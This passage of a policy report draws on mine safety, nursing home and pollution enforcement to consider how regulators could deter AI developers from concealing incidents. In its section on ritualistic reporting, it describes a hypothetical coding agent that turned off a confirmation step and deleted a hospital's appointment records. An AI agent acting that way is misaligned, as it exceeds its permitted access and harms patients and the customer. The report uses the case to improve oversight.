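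Congress responded in June 2006 with the Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response (MINER) Act. The amended law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, requires an operator to notify MSHA within 15 minutes of realising that someone has died at the mine, or that someone is injured or trapped in a way that has a reasonable potential to cause death. Missing the deadline carries its own penalty, which the U.S. Code's *30 USC 820* sets at between $5,000 and $60,000. By August 2026, the government had raised the range to between $7,555 and $90,649, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Unwarrantable failure and immediate notification*.

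This design penalises the disclosure failure separately from the incident. MSHA can penalise a late call even if the operator did nothing to cause the explosion, and an operator that did cause it still has a reason to call promptly. Because the penalty has a minimum, a sympathetic judge can no longer reduce it to a token amount. The smaller of the two Sago penalties was less than a third of the new minimum.

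The deadline still leaves some room for argument because it runs from when the operator realises what has happened, and a company with poor internal communication might honestly claim that it realised late. The penalty range also does not rise automatically with the delay, as a daily or hourly penalty would, so the same range applies to an operator that calls after 16 minutes and one that calls after 84.

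It is also unclear how far the rule would apply to incidents that a firm can hide. Mine operators cannot conceal a death for long, so MSHA will almost always discover a late notification and can deter it with a fairly small fine. If the chance of detection were one in ten, a $60,000 penalty would cost a firm that stays silent only $6,000 on average. The operator in the next major mine disaster had been hiding hazards, which are much easier to conceal than deaths.

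### Upper Big Branch and the two sets of books

On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine operated by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. Investigators concluded that ignited methane had set off a massive coal dust explosion. *Upper Big Branch*, a report for the state's governor by McAteer, Beall and colleagues (2011), called the disaster "a failure of basic coal mine safety practices".

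Federal law required the mine to keep an examination book, open to inspectors and miners, listing every hazard its examiners found. The company also kept a production and maintenance book, and MSHA found that it recorded hazards too. Keeping the second book was legal, but leaving hazards out of the examination book was an offence. Safety+Health, in *MSHA: UBB had two sets of books*, reported that Kevin Stricklin, the agency's administrator for coal, pointed to three dates on which the production book recorded safety problems that the official book omitted.

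These omissions were more than careless bookkeeping. MSHA interviewed 266 people, and Stricklin said some of their testimony showed that managers knew chronic hazards were going unrecorded (*Mine safety agency offers self-criticism in probe of 2010 disaster*, Government Executive, 2011). The company had also discouraged workers from reporting safety problems, and its staff warned people at the mine whenever inspectors arrived. At Baryulgil, the inspectors themselves had given the warning. Managers at both mines could therefore prepare for visits, and inspectors did not see normal working conditions.

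Of the five kinds of disclosure failure, the official book was a partial report, and the warnings obstructed the inspections that might have exposed it. Investigators can use a second book like this one to establish what a company knew, because a company has to record its real problems somewhere if it wants to fix them or plan around them. In this case, investigators compared the two books only after 29 people had died. An AI developer's bug tracker, internal messages and agent logs could also help establish what the developer knew, if it has a duty to keep them and the regulator can obtain them.

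### Why the pattern sanction was not used

MSHA already had a severe sanction for mines that repeatedly broke the rules. In 1977 Congress gave it the power to issue a "pattern of violations" notice to a mine with a history of significant and substantial violations, meaning those reasonably likely to lead to a serious injury. If an inspector found another such violation within 90 days of the notice, the inspector had to order miners out of the affected area. This would stop production there, which could cost a company far more than a fine. According to The Pump Handle, a public-health blog, MSHA did not use the power until 12 April 2011, a year after the explosion.

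The agency's rules made the sanction hard to impose. MSHA counted only violations that had become final, so a company could keep a citation out of the calculation by contesting it. After the MINER Act raised penalties, companies contested many more citations, and the resulting backlog meant a case could take years. MSHA also sent a warning letter and gave the mine time to improve before imposing the sanction. Upper Big Branch received such a letter in late 2007, reduced its rate of serious violations enough to escape the sanction, and later accumulated serious violations again. A firm that behaves well only while under threat follows much the same plan as the firm in the repeated game that conceals every other incident.

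In 2009 an error in the computer program that screened mines for a potential pattern of violations left Upper Big Branch off the list, which removed the last chance to intervene. Without the error, the mine would have received another warning, though not necessarily the sanction. In 2013 MSHA abolished the warning letter and stopped requiring violations to be final before it counted them.

The theory of escalating enforcement favours warnings and time to comply, but these helped a dangerous mine avoid the top sanction. The mine could return to its old behaviour without its record counting against it. A regulator can reduce this problem by making the second warning period shorter than the first, or by skipping it. It also needs to count contested violations at least provisionally, because otherwise a firm with enough lawyers can keep its record clean by contesting citations. The drawback is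 that some contested citations will turn out to be mistaken, and a firm that has lost production in the meantime cannot easily recover it.

### Penalties for the company and its managers

MSHA fined the company more than $10 million. EHS Today's *MSHA Says Corporate Culture Led to Upper Big Branch Mine Explosion* reports that the agency identified unlawful policies and practices as the root cause, including the intimidation of miners, the advance warnings and the two sets of books. Alpha Natural Resources, which had by then bought Massey, reached an agreement worth about $209 million with federal prosecutors. It included payments to the victims' families, spending on safety and research, and the settlement of outstanding fines. In return, the prosecutors did not charge the company but remained free to charge individuals.

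Alpha's shareholders thus paid for much of what Massey's managers had done, just as Xstrata had faced the costs of an accident at Gretley that happened before it owned the mine. A sale can weaken deterrence if the people who conceal an incident expect to be paid and leave before anyone finds out. A careful buyer may lower its offer, but only for problems it can discover. This is an argument for holding individuals responsible as well as companies.

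Several people at Massey went to prison. The mine's chief of security received three years for lying to investigators and trying to have documents destroyed. He had told them that the mine had no practice of warning staff about inspections, though he had ordered the warnings himself. A superintendent who admitted helping to give the warnings and falsify records received 21 months. Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, received one year in April 2016 for conspiring to violate mine safety standards. Steinzor and Tracy (2016), in *When a Workplace Tragedy Is Also a Crime*, described him as one of the first chief executives to go to jail for such behaviour and hoped that others would think twice.

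The security chief's sentence was three times as long as that of Blankenship, who ran the company. Blankenship received the maximum for his offence, but wilfully violating a mine safety standard was only a misdemeanour, while lying to federal investigators was a felony. The jury acquitted him of the more serious charges, which included making false statements to investors about safety. It is much easier to prove that someone answered a direct question falsely than to prove that an executive several levels up knew what a report had left out. A regulator that wants to reach senior people for disclosure failures could require a named executive to certify each incident report, so that there is a specific statement to test.

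### Inspections, penalties and public records

The American cases leave open whether larger penalties change what mines do before a disaster. Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, used data on US mines from 2004 to 2009, when penalties and inspections increased separately. Mines did not improve safety when only penalties rose. When inspections also increased, accidents fell significantly. The study measured the effect of the threat of enforcement, not of repairs made after an inspection. Its results may not hold elsewhere, but they are consistent with the view that a fine does little to deter a firm that does not expect to be caught.

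Publicity is another way to penalize a bad record. After Upper Big Branch, Congress included a section on mine safety in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a law mainly about financial regulation. The section required companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety violations, proposed penalties and deaths. They also had to tell investors promptly about certain serious events, such as a notice of a pattern of violations.

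MSHA already published the same safety records on its website, so the law mostly changed where the information appeared and who was likely to read it. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to file with the commission against mines whose owners did not, before and after the rule took effect. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between their changes measures the effect of the rule. Citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by about 13 percent at the affected mines relative to the others. Labour productivity also fell, by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that the companies put time and effort into safety rather than only changing their paperwork.

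The comparison assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike. Large listed companies may have reacted more strongly than small private ones to the disaster or to the stricter enforcement that followed, in which case part of the measured effect would not be due to the financial reports. Injury figures also come from the mine operators, who had a new reason to under-report. The fall in citations is less open to this problem because inspectors issue them, although companies can interfere with inspections too, as happened at Upper Big Branch.

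The mining rule is hard to apply to AI incidents mainly because it gave investors information that a regulator had already collected and checked. Mine inspectors visit in person and record what they find. If an AI regulator published incident counts that came only from developers, the most candid developer would look the most dangerous. Publishing confirmed disclosure failures would avoid that problem, since a company could keep its record clean by reporting properly.

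## Nursing homes: trust, shaming and unreported harm

Mine managers and inspectors in New South Wales could describe how trust between them collapsed after Gretley, but nobody had figures showing how this affected safety. Australian nursing homes provide better evidence. In the late 1980s, John Braithwaite and the criminologist Toni Makkai began recording what managers and inspectors thought, then tracked how well each home complied with the law.

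Australian governments regulated nursing homes only loosely until a series of scandals in the 1980s over residents who lay for hours in urine-soaked sheets or had bedsores the size of a fist. In 1987 the federal government introduced 31 national standards, which covered privacy and freedom of choice as well as health care and safety.

Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, studied 410 nursing homes around Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Adelaide. They chose 242 at random, after grouping homes by size, ownership and residents' level of disability, and added 168 others that inspectors visited in the same regions. Between May 1988 and March 1990 they interviewed each home's director of nursing, in effect its chief executive. Of the randomly chosen homes, 96 percent took part.

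Braithwaite and Makkai measured compliance using the official inspections. A team of at least two people, including a registered nurse, spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home and rated every standard as met, partly met or not met. Braithwaite and Makkai added these ratings into a score from 0 to 31, and the average home scored 26. They also sent experienced nurses to rate some homes independently on the same day. The nurses' scores correlated with the official ones at 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The directors' ratings of their own homes correlated with the official scores at 0.88, but this is a weaker check because the directors had already seen the inspectors' ratings.

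Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months later. In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) measured improvement by analysing the second score while controlling for the first, to isolate the change. By the second inspection, 103 of the homes had a new director. The researchers sent a questionnaire to the other 238 directors, and 83 percent completed it. They also surveyed 258 inspectors about their methods and received usable answers from 74 percent.

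### Expected penalties had almost no effect

If managers weigh risks as economists often assume, homes should comply better when their directors expect a larger penalty for non-compliance. To estimate the expected penalty from each sanction, Braithwaite and Makkai multiplied the director's perceived chance that the regulator would find out, the perceived chance that it would then impose the sanction, and how severe the director thought the sanction would be. They added up the results for five sanctions. The federal government could stop funding new residents, withhold an annual funding increase or cut off all funding, while a state government could prosecute the home or withdraw its licence.

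Directors rated severity by comparing each sanction with losing funding for new residents. The median director thought losing all federal funding would be five times as bad. On average, directors put the chance of federal detection at 0.76 and the chance of then losing all funding at 0.42. These figures give an expected penalty of 0.76 × 0.42 × 5, or about 1.6 times the severity of a certain loss of funding for new residents.

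The total expected penalty had almost no correlation with compliance, whether inspectors scored it (−0.01) or the directors themselves did (0.02). The one consistent exception was the perceived chance that the state government would detect violations, which had a correlation of 0.10 with the inspectors' scores and accounted for about 1 percent of the variation between homes.

Braithwaite and Makkai tried eight ways to rescue the theory. They looked separately at directors who owned their homes, at profit-making homes, and at directors who said they had thought about the legal consequences of non-compliance. They also allowed for the cost of meeting each standard, although many directors could only guess at it. None of this revealed a general deterrent effect.

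This does not show that a regulator can do without penalties. Every home faced the same federal sanctions, so the study compared directors who had different impressions of the same system. When the directors were interviewed, none of their homes had yet faced formal enforcement under the new standards, and Braithwaite and Makkai thought the directors had unrealistically high expectations of detection and punishment. AI developers will similarly be guessing at what a new regulator would do until it has completed a few cases.

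The size and form of a penalty may also matter. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties* quotes a warning that fines below half a percent of a US nursing home's annual patient revenue may not deter violations, while very large ones could damage its finances. Even a fine of the right size can harm residents. The head of a US nursing home trade association told Makkai and Braithwaite that an owner who resented a fine would take the money from food or medical supplies instead of profits. An AI developer could similarly pay a fine by cutting its safety team's budget.

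### The managers on whom deterrence worked

Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, tested the theory again with data from both rounds. They found that expected penalties did improve compliance among directors who scored low on emotionality, a measure of how easily a person's feelings are aroused. Among directors who scored high, larger expected penalties went with worse compliance. These opposite effects could partly cancel out in an average, which may be one reason the overall effect was so small.

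There is some reason for caution. The 1991 analysis tested for the same difference in the first round and did not find it. Makkai and Braithwaite also tested whether deterrence depended on profit status, ownership, attention to sanctions, belief in the law or the cost of compliance, and none of these mattered. Six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

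Directors' feelings of guilt also predicted how well their homes complied later. Makkai and Braithwaite still thought it would be foolish to conclude that regulation could work without sanctions or social disapproval.

Another reason to start with persuasion is that threats may make some managers behave worse, and a regulator cannot identify those managers before choosing a penalty.

### What trust was worth

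*Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994) found that compliance improved after inspections in which nursing home directors believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. This supports the view that managers try to live up to trust rather than exploit it. The paper recommends that regulators start with dialogue and trust, and escalate to punishment if a firm abuses them, which is close to tit-for-tat.

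But inspectors were more distrustful towards homes that were already at risk of slipping into poor care. If inspectors can recognise a failing home, the homes they distrust will tend to get worse whatever the inspectors do, so trust will look more effective than it is.

In their 1996 study, Makkai and Braithwaite measured six aspects of fair treatment, including consistency, impartiality and the chance to have mistakes corrected. Only one, the director's sense of having had some control over the process, was significantly associated with improved compliance. They measured it by asking directors whether the team had listened and whether their comments had influenced the ratings. An AI regulator could give a developer that sense of control fairly cheaply by sharing its draft findings about an incident report and answering the developer's objections before finalizing the findings.

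### Disapproval that leaves room for repair

Braithwaite's earlier theory of "reintegrative shaming" holds that a regulator should express clear disapproval of what someone did while continuing to treat that person as a responsible member of the community. Stigmatising shaming treats the person as bad, which the theory predicts will make their behaviour worse. A third approach is to be tolerant and understanding, and express little disapproval.

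*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) sorted inspection teams into three groups by their attitudes to enforcement: reintegrative, stigmatising and tolerant. Homes visited by reintegrative teams improved afterwards, those visited by stigmatising teams got worse by about the same amount, and those visited by tolerant teams fell in between. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) put the improvement and the decline at 39 percent each, in an analysis of 331 homes, and described the result for tolerant teams as an intermediate fall.

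The average home's compliance score cannot have risen by 39 percent, because it was already 26 out of 31 in the first round. The book's graph of the result runs from minus two to plus two. If that scale is in points on the compliance score, the change was at most about two standards per home. Two points would be about 39 percent of the five points that the average home was missing, which may be where the percentage comes from. That is still a substantial effect for an inspector's attitude, but much smaller than the percentage suggests.

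Reintegrative inspectors could be very tough. At a Chicago home with many uncorrected problems, an inspector told the staff that they would be close to losing their full licence if the next visit went badly. He then looked around the room and said that they seemed like nice people and he would hate to see it happen. An inspector in Massachusetts advised colleagues not to smile while delivering bad news, because managers would later claim not to have understood how serious it was.

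This approach also requires inspectors to be firm. Braithwaite and colleagues saw US inspectors complain repeatedly, with little result, about homes that tied residents to chairs or beds. When inspectors began to confront managers and insist on change, some homes cut their use of physical restraints by much more than 39 percent in a year. Inspections mattered partly because they led staff to meet after the inspectors had left.

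For a disclosure failure, the regulator would tell the developer that leaving out a material fact was serious, explain why, and say what would correct the record. It would not call the company dishonest because of one bad report. The regulator might also do better to speak to the executive who approved the report. The average home in the study had about forty staff, and its director could feel personally ashamed of a bad result, whereas a reprimand sent to a large AI company's legal department may never reach anyone who feels responsible.

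Respectful confrontation worked best when the inspector already knew the director. Braithwaite and colleagues therefore opposed rotating inspectors constantly, although familiarity can make inspectors too lenient. They suggested pairing an inspector who knew the home with one who did not.

### How far the studies show cause and effect

Controlling for the first score rules out the possibility that friendly inspectors happened to visit good homes, but the homes they visited may have been about to improve for other reasons, such as a new owner or an able deputy. Braithwaite and colleagues acknowledged that they had been unable to run randomised trials.

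Another weakness is that government inspectors produced both outcome scores, so a home's apparent improvement could partly reflect more lenient scoring. The independent nurses showed that two raters could agree about a home on a given day, but they did not re-rate every home in the second round. The researchers also classified inspectors by their stated attitudes, which may differ from how they behaved in a particular home.

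An experiment on individual offenders gives reason for more caution. *Reintegrative Shaming, Procedural Justice, and Recidivism* analysed a trial in Canberra that assigned drink-drivers either to ordinary prosecution or to a restorative justice conference, where offenders discuss the harm they caused and how to repair it. The type of proceeding had no direct effect on reoffending. In either setting, offenders who experienced reintegrative shaming and fair treatment reoffended less, but the trial did not randomly assign those experiences. People already inclined to reform may have been more likely to see the process as fair.

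Research on corporate crime also suggests that individual strategies have little or no deterrent effect on companies, while a mixture of interventions probably has the most. Braithwaite (2016) quotes this conclusion in *In Search of Donald Campbell*.

The nursing home results are too weak to justify giving up a sanction, but they do justify a respectful manner and a fair hearing, which regulators can offer with little downside even if the effect turns out to be smaller than it looked.

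### Ritualism

A home can also score well without giving good care. Braithwaite and colleagues use "ritualism" to mean following the procedures a rule requires while losing sight of its purpose. They borrowed the term from the sociologist Robert Merton, who used it for people who follow the accepted means but have given up on the goals.

One US home they visited had rodent droppings, staff who had not learned to resuscitate a patient, and medication sheets that a doctor and a pharmacist had signed while they were still blank. Inspectors had previously required it to put goals in each resident's care plan. The home added goals, but the plans did nothing for the residents. One goal was for a resident to smoke in their room on only three days a week, and another was for a resident to control "upset and demanding behavior" twice a day.

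Measurement can encourage staff to focus on satisfying inspectors. If inspectors count how many residents attend activities, staff can wheel in residents who are asleep. When Australia began asking homes to demonstrate continuous improvement, one director kept a list of improvements at the back of her notebook for the next visit. Others told researchers about letting something get worse so that they could improve it later.

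Regulators can be ritualistic as well. In a New York trial, the protocol called for inspectors to judge the treatment of bedsores only from patients' charts. One inspector instead watched the care being given and saw that it was inadequate and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators counted this as an error.

Adding more rules often makes the problem worse. By 1986 the United States had more than 500 federal standards for nursing homes, and most states had at least 500 more of their own. Inspectors could not check them all, so they looked for problems, searched the list for a suitable rule to cite, and marked most of the rest as met. One team in Chicago passed a home on every dietary standard because its dietary problems were too serious to check in the time available. Two weeks later, a specialist failed it on many of them. Australia's 31 broad standards produced more consistent ratings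 because a team could discuss the evidence for each one. Braithwaite and colleagues accepted that the studies comparing the two countries had small samples and design flaws, but their own observations supported the same conclusion.

AI incident reports could become ritualistic in the same way. The developer whose coding agent wiped a hospital's appointment records could file its report on time and fill in every box.

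| Question on the form | Ritualistic answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | An agent carried out an unintended data operation | The agent bypassed a confirmation step and deleted 4,000 appointments |
| Who was affected? | One business customer | 4,000 patients, of whom 60 missed treatment |
| What was the cause? | Deployment guidance was not followed | The agent's permissions allowed it to turn off the confirmation step |
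| What has changed? | Guidance updated and staff retrained | Permissions removed, and the same task repeated 200 times without a bypass |

The answers in the middle column may all be true, and if the form contains only these questions, the regulator may struggle to prove that the developer left out anything required. A fine would be hard to defend, but the regulator can send the report back, ask how the developer knows the problem is fixed, and escalate if the answers remain uninformative.

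An Australian inspector suspected that a nursing home was treating wounds badly. The home had only two current cases, so she added a resident who had recently died. She compared the home's policies and records with what she saw on a resident's body, and interviewed the resident and staff. She found the same failings in all three cases, but management insisted that these were only documentation oversights. An AI regulator could similarly choose a few incidents and compare the developer's reports with its logs, the engineers' recollections and the customer's account.

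### Falls that nursing homes did not report

The Australian inspectors looked for poor care themselves, so the studies by Braithwaite and Makkai cannot show how often homes did not report harm. Evidence on underreporting comes from the United States, where researchers have checked homes' reports against hospital bills.

US nursing homes regularly assess their residents and enter the results in a national database called the Minimum Data Set. They must record whether a resident has had a fall that caused a major injury, and the government uses the answers in the quality ratings it publishes. A home therefore has a reason to leave falls out. But a resident who breaks a hip will usually go to hospital, and the hospital has no reason to protect the home's rating and will bill Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

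*Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) found about 151,000 major injury falls among nursing home residents in Medicare claims from 2011 to 2015. Homes had reported 57.5 percent of them. They reported about 63 percent of falls by long-stay residents but 47 percent of those by short-stay residents, and they were less likely to report a fall if the resident was not white.

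In 2025 the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a similar comparison using more recent data. Homes had failed to report 43 percent of the falls that led to a major injury and a hospital stay. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report their falls, so a family that relied on the ratings might have chosen a home because it left falls unreported.

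The two studies used different data and methods but found almost the same rate of non-reporting. The federal government held both sets of records throughout, and it was paying for the hospital treatment of injuries that its own quality ratings left out.

### Estimating the rate of silence

The method requires a list of incidents compiled by someone other than the regulated firm. The regulator matches that list against the firm's reports and counts the incidents the firm left out. If hospitals recorded 1,000 serious falls and nursing homes reported 570 of them, the homes failed to report 43 percent.

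The regulator can also estimate how many incidents neither source recorded. Suppose that homes reported 700 serious falls, including 130 that do not appear in the hospital records. The hospitals then recorded 570 of the 700 reported falls, or about 81 percent. If they recorded the same share of unreported falls, the 1,000 falls in their records are about 81 percent of the true total, which is therefore roughly 1,230. The two lists together contain 1,130 different falls, so about 100 are missing from both.

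This second estimate assumes that appearing in one list does not change a fall's chance of appearing in the other, which is unlikely to be quite true. A very serious fall is harder for a home to hide and more likely to lead to a hospital stay, so the lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate of the total will be too low.

An unmatched incident also doesn't prove concealment. The home may have recorded the fall but wrongly classed the injury as less than major, or the hospital may have made a mistake. The regulator still has to ask the home for an explanation, but the comparison gives it a short list of homes to ask and an estimate of the detection probability, which it would otherwise have to guess.

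For AI incidents, the independent list might come from customers' logs, insurance claims, hospitals or the operators of computer systems that an agent entered without permission. Matching would be harder than with Medicare records, which identify each patient. A regulator could make it easier by requiring every incident report to include the time, the model version and the customer affected. The method would still miss incidents that never left the developer's own computers, and firms may report those less often than incidents that outsiders can see.

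### Australia's Serious Incident Response Scheme

Broken hips are easier to detect from hospital bills than neglect, theft or psychological abuse. Australia's Serious Incident Response Scheme, which began in residential aged care in April 2021, covers those last three as well as unreasonable force, sexual misconduct, unexpected deaths, the improper use of restraints, and residents who go missing.

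The previous rules exempted homes from reporting many assaults by residents with cognitive impairments such as dementia. Homes reported fewer than 6,000 alleged assaults a year under those rules, while the consultancy KPMG estimated that another 27,000 to 39,000 were exempt. On those figures, the regulator heard about less than a fifth of alleged assaults even if every home obeyed the law. More harm can therefore go unreported because the rules don't cover it than because homes break the rules.

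Under the scheme, a home must report the most serious incidents within 24 hours of becoming aware of them and has 30 days to report the others. The most serious incidents include unexpected deaths and incidents that caused, or could reasonably have been expected to cause, an injury needing treatment, so some near misses count.

The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, which runs the scheme, has a range of responses much like an enforcement pyramid. It can require a home to investigate further, issue a compliance notice, accept a binding undertaking or ask a court to impose a civil penalty. In the worst cases it can remove a provider's right to deliver government-funded care.

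If reports rise under such a scheme, care may have become worse or homes may have become more honest, and the regulator cannot tell which from the reports alone. It can instead compare similar homes, send inspectors first to those that report unusually few incidents, and give the inspectors ambulance, hospital and police records.

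## Air and water pollution: closer scrutiny for repeat violators

US pollution agencies can inspect only some of the plants they supervise, and they choose which ones partly by past conduct. A plant that breaks the rules repeatedly gets more inspections and larger fines until it has fixed its violations. Economists have studied this approach with far more data than exist for mines or nursing homes, partly because large water polluters must report their discharges every month.

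The theory behind closer scrutiny of repeat violators began with Harrington (1988), *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, which tried to explain why many US plants complied when the simplest economic model of enforcement predicted that they would not. In that model, a plant complies only if complying costs no more than the expected fine. A later paper, *Regulatory dealing*, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violators it knew about and that the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied a significant part of the time.

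Raising fines was difficult because many states capped them, for instance at $5,000 a day. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, also quotes Harrington's view that severe but rarely used penalties "might seem capricious and unfair".

Some of the apparent compliance came from the way agencies kept records. Heyes points out that "compliant" is almost always their default category, so the label may mean only that nobody has shown otherwise. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office estimated that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air-pollution limits really were. A White House study found that 65 percent of sources were in violation, but only 11 percent of the time. Compliance was lower than official figures suggested, though apparently still higher than the fines could explain.

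### Harrington's two groups

Harrington's answer was that a plant cares about how the regulator will treat it later. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) restates his model and tests it in a laboratory. The regulator puts each plant in a low-scrutiny or a high-scrutiny group, and the plant decides in every round whether to comply. If inspectors catch a low-scrutiny plant violating, it pays a small fine and moves to the high-scrutiny group. If they find a high-scrutiny plant complying, it has a chance of moving back. The model assumes that an inspection always reveals whether the plant is complying.

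| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of complying for one round | 200 |
| p₁, p₂ | Chance of an inspection in the low- and high-scrutiny groups | 0.2, 0.5 |
| F₁, F₂ | Fine for a detected violation in each group | 50, 300 |
| u | Chance of moving down after an inspection in the high-scrutiny group finds compliance | 0.9 |
| w | Value of the next round relative to this one | 0.9 |

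The expected fine is 0.2 × 50 = 10 in the low-scrutiny group and 0.5 × 300 = 150 in the high-scrutiny group. Complying costs 200, so a plant that considered only the current round would violate in either group.

Suppose the plant never complies. In the high-scrutiny group it pays an average of 150 every round, a discounted total of 150/(1 − 0.9) = 1,500. In the low-scrutiny group its total cost, V, is 10 now plus the discounted cost of whichever group it is in next. That gives V = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8V + 0.2 × 1,500), so V = 1,000. Being in the low-scrutiny group therefore saves the plant 500.

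Now suppose that the plant complies for one round while it is in the high-scrutiny group. It pays 200 instead of an expected 150, so complying costs it an extra 50. In return, it has a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance of moving down in the next round. That chance is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 500 = 202.5, about four times the extra cost. In general, a plant in the high-scrutiny group complies when

c ≤ p₂F₂ + w × p₂ × u × L, where L = (p₂F₂ − p₁F₁)/(1 − w + w × p₁).

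L is the saving of 500. In the example, the plant would comply at any cost up to 352.5, more than twice the expected fine. Economists call this effect leverage.

Leverage doesn't make the plant comply while it is in the low-scrutiny group. A violation there carries an expected fine of 10 and a risk of moving to closer scrutiny that is equivalent to a cost of about 50. The total of about 60 is much less than the 200 it costs to comply. The total costs of the plant's main options are as follows.

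| Plan | Starting in the low-scrutiny group | Starting in the high-scrutiny group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Comply only in the high-scrutiny group | 599 | 877 |
| Never comply | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The plant's best plan is to cheat until inspectors catch it, comply until the regulator moves it out of the high-scrutiny group, and then cheat again. It complies only while in that group, which is 31 percent of the time. This is still more compliance than the regulator could get by treating every round alike. The two-group system inspects the plant in about 29 percent of rounds. If the regulator applied that inspection rate to every round and always charged the maximum fine of 300, the expected fine would be about 88, too low to make the plant comply.

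The system depends on plants being able to return to the low-scrutiny group. If u fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the highest cost at which the plant would comply would drop from 352.5 to 172.5, and the plant in the example would stop complying altogether. Cason and Gangadharan mention a version by the economist Joseph Greenberg with an extra group for habitual offenders, which no plant can leave. This version can reduce violations dramatically, but if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant plant for a violator, every plant eventually ends up in that group and the regulator has to inspect all of them in every round.

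Cason and Gangadharan paid 114 Purdue University students to play the part of the plant. With the values in the example, the model predicts that plants never comply in the low-scrutiny group and always comply in the high-scrutiny group. The students complied 11 percent of the time in the low-scrutiny group and 63 percent in the high-scrutiny group. As the model predicts, they violated more when compliance cost more or when it was harder to return to the low-scrutiny group, but their behaviour changed gradually instead of switching at a threshold. A regulator should therefore expect leverage to work on some firms and fail on others in the same position.

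Harrington's model is one explanation of the puzzle. *Regulatory dealing* proposes another, that the EPA tolerated violations in some contexts in exchange for more compliance in others. Both theories fit the observation that a regulator often leaves violations unpunished, so we can't use that observation to choose between them.

### High-priority violators under the Clean Air Act

The EPA and state agencies enforced the Clean Air Act with a system much like Harrington's. They classed plants with particularly serious or repeated violations as high-priority violators, and a plant could lose that status only by resolving all its outstanding violations, including minor ones.

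One Texas oil refinery entered the status in 2011, after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, causing a benzene leak. When the refinery had a small release the next year, its fine was double the usual amount because of this status. It left the status in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control, including major upgrades to its emissions monitoring.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimated what this system achieved in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), using quarterly records from 2007 to 2013 on 107,705 plants in seven polluting sectors. Their 2018 working paper describes the records in detail. The records show that treatment differed sharply by plants' status.

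| Status | Inspected in a given quarter | Fined in a given quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | 0.15% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | 2.75% | $610 |
| High-priority violator | 39.6% | 11.9% | $8,050 |

High-priority violators also broke the rules more often, so these averages don't prove that agencies punished the same conduct more severely. Blundell and colleagues built a model to address this. They first estimated how likely the agencies were to inspect, fine or reclassify a plant, given its record, industry and region. They then estimated what costs would explain when plants invested in pollution control. If a plant invests as soon as it faces modest fines, for example, investment must be fairly cheap for it. Finally, they simulated how plants would behave under other rules.

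In the simplest version of the model, an investment was as costly to a plant as $480,000 in fines. Each quarter as a high-priority violator was as costly as a $10,900 fine, on top of the extra fines and inspections. Blundell and colleagues suggest the status may have damaged plants' reputations and their relations with local people. Reporters had obtained and published an EPA watch list of high-priority violators that were slow to resolve their violations.

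The main simulation removed escalation. Fines were the same for all violators in the same industry and region with similar potential to cause harm, and high-priority status carried no separate burden. With total fines unchanged, pollution damage rose by 164 percent. Keeping damage at its original level required 519 percent more in fines. In the working paper, the percentages were slightly higher, and average damage was about $1.5 million per plant per quarter with escalation and $4.0 million without it.

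These estimates depend heavily on cost differences between plants. When the working paper assumed that every plant had the same costs, removing escalation increased damage by only about 21 percent, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no increase. Blundell and colleagues had good reason to prefer the version with varying costs, because it reproduced how often plants made repeated investments much better. Theory had not settled how much such differences matter. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, had shown that Harrington's results might not hold if the regulator didn't know each firm's costs. In the Clean Air Act simulations, the regulator could not tailor its treatment to each plant's costs, and escalation was more valuable when those costs varied.

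### More inspections or larger fines

Blundell and colleagues changed the fines and the cost of high-priority status in their simulation but kept the inspection rules the same. The 164 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the value of closer inspection, despite the study's title. Inspections roughly doubled in the simulation only because many more plants became high-priority violators.

A regulator can respond to repeat violations by raising the fine for the next one or by inspecting more often, which makes it more likely to find the next one. Harrington's model can be used to separate the two effects. If the regulator in the example inspected both groups at the low rate of 0.2 and only the fine rose, from 50 to 300, a plant in the high-scrutiny group would comply if doing so cost up to about 89. If every violation drew a fine of 300 and only the inspection rate rose, from 0.2 to 0.5,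 the plant would comply at a cost of up to about 280. More frequent inspections raise the expected fine and give a compliant plant more chances to show that it complies, but they also cost the regulator more. The gap between the two results would change with other starting values.

In the Clean Air Act simulations, doubling fines for high-priority violators, who already faced the harshest penalties, reduced average damage by only about 3 percent, from $1.51 million to $1.47 million. Charging violators for the full extra damage they caused reduced average damage by 13 percent, but total fines were 182 times as high.

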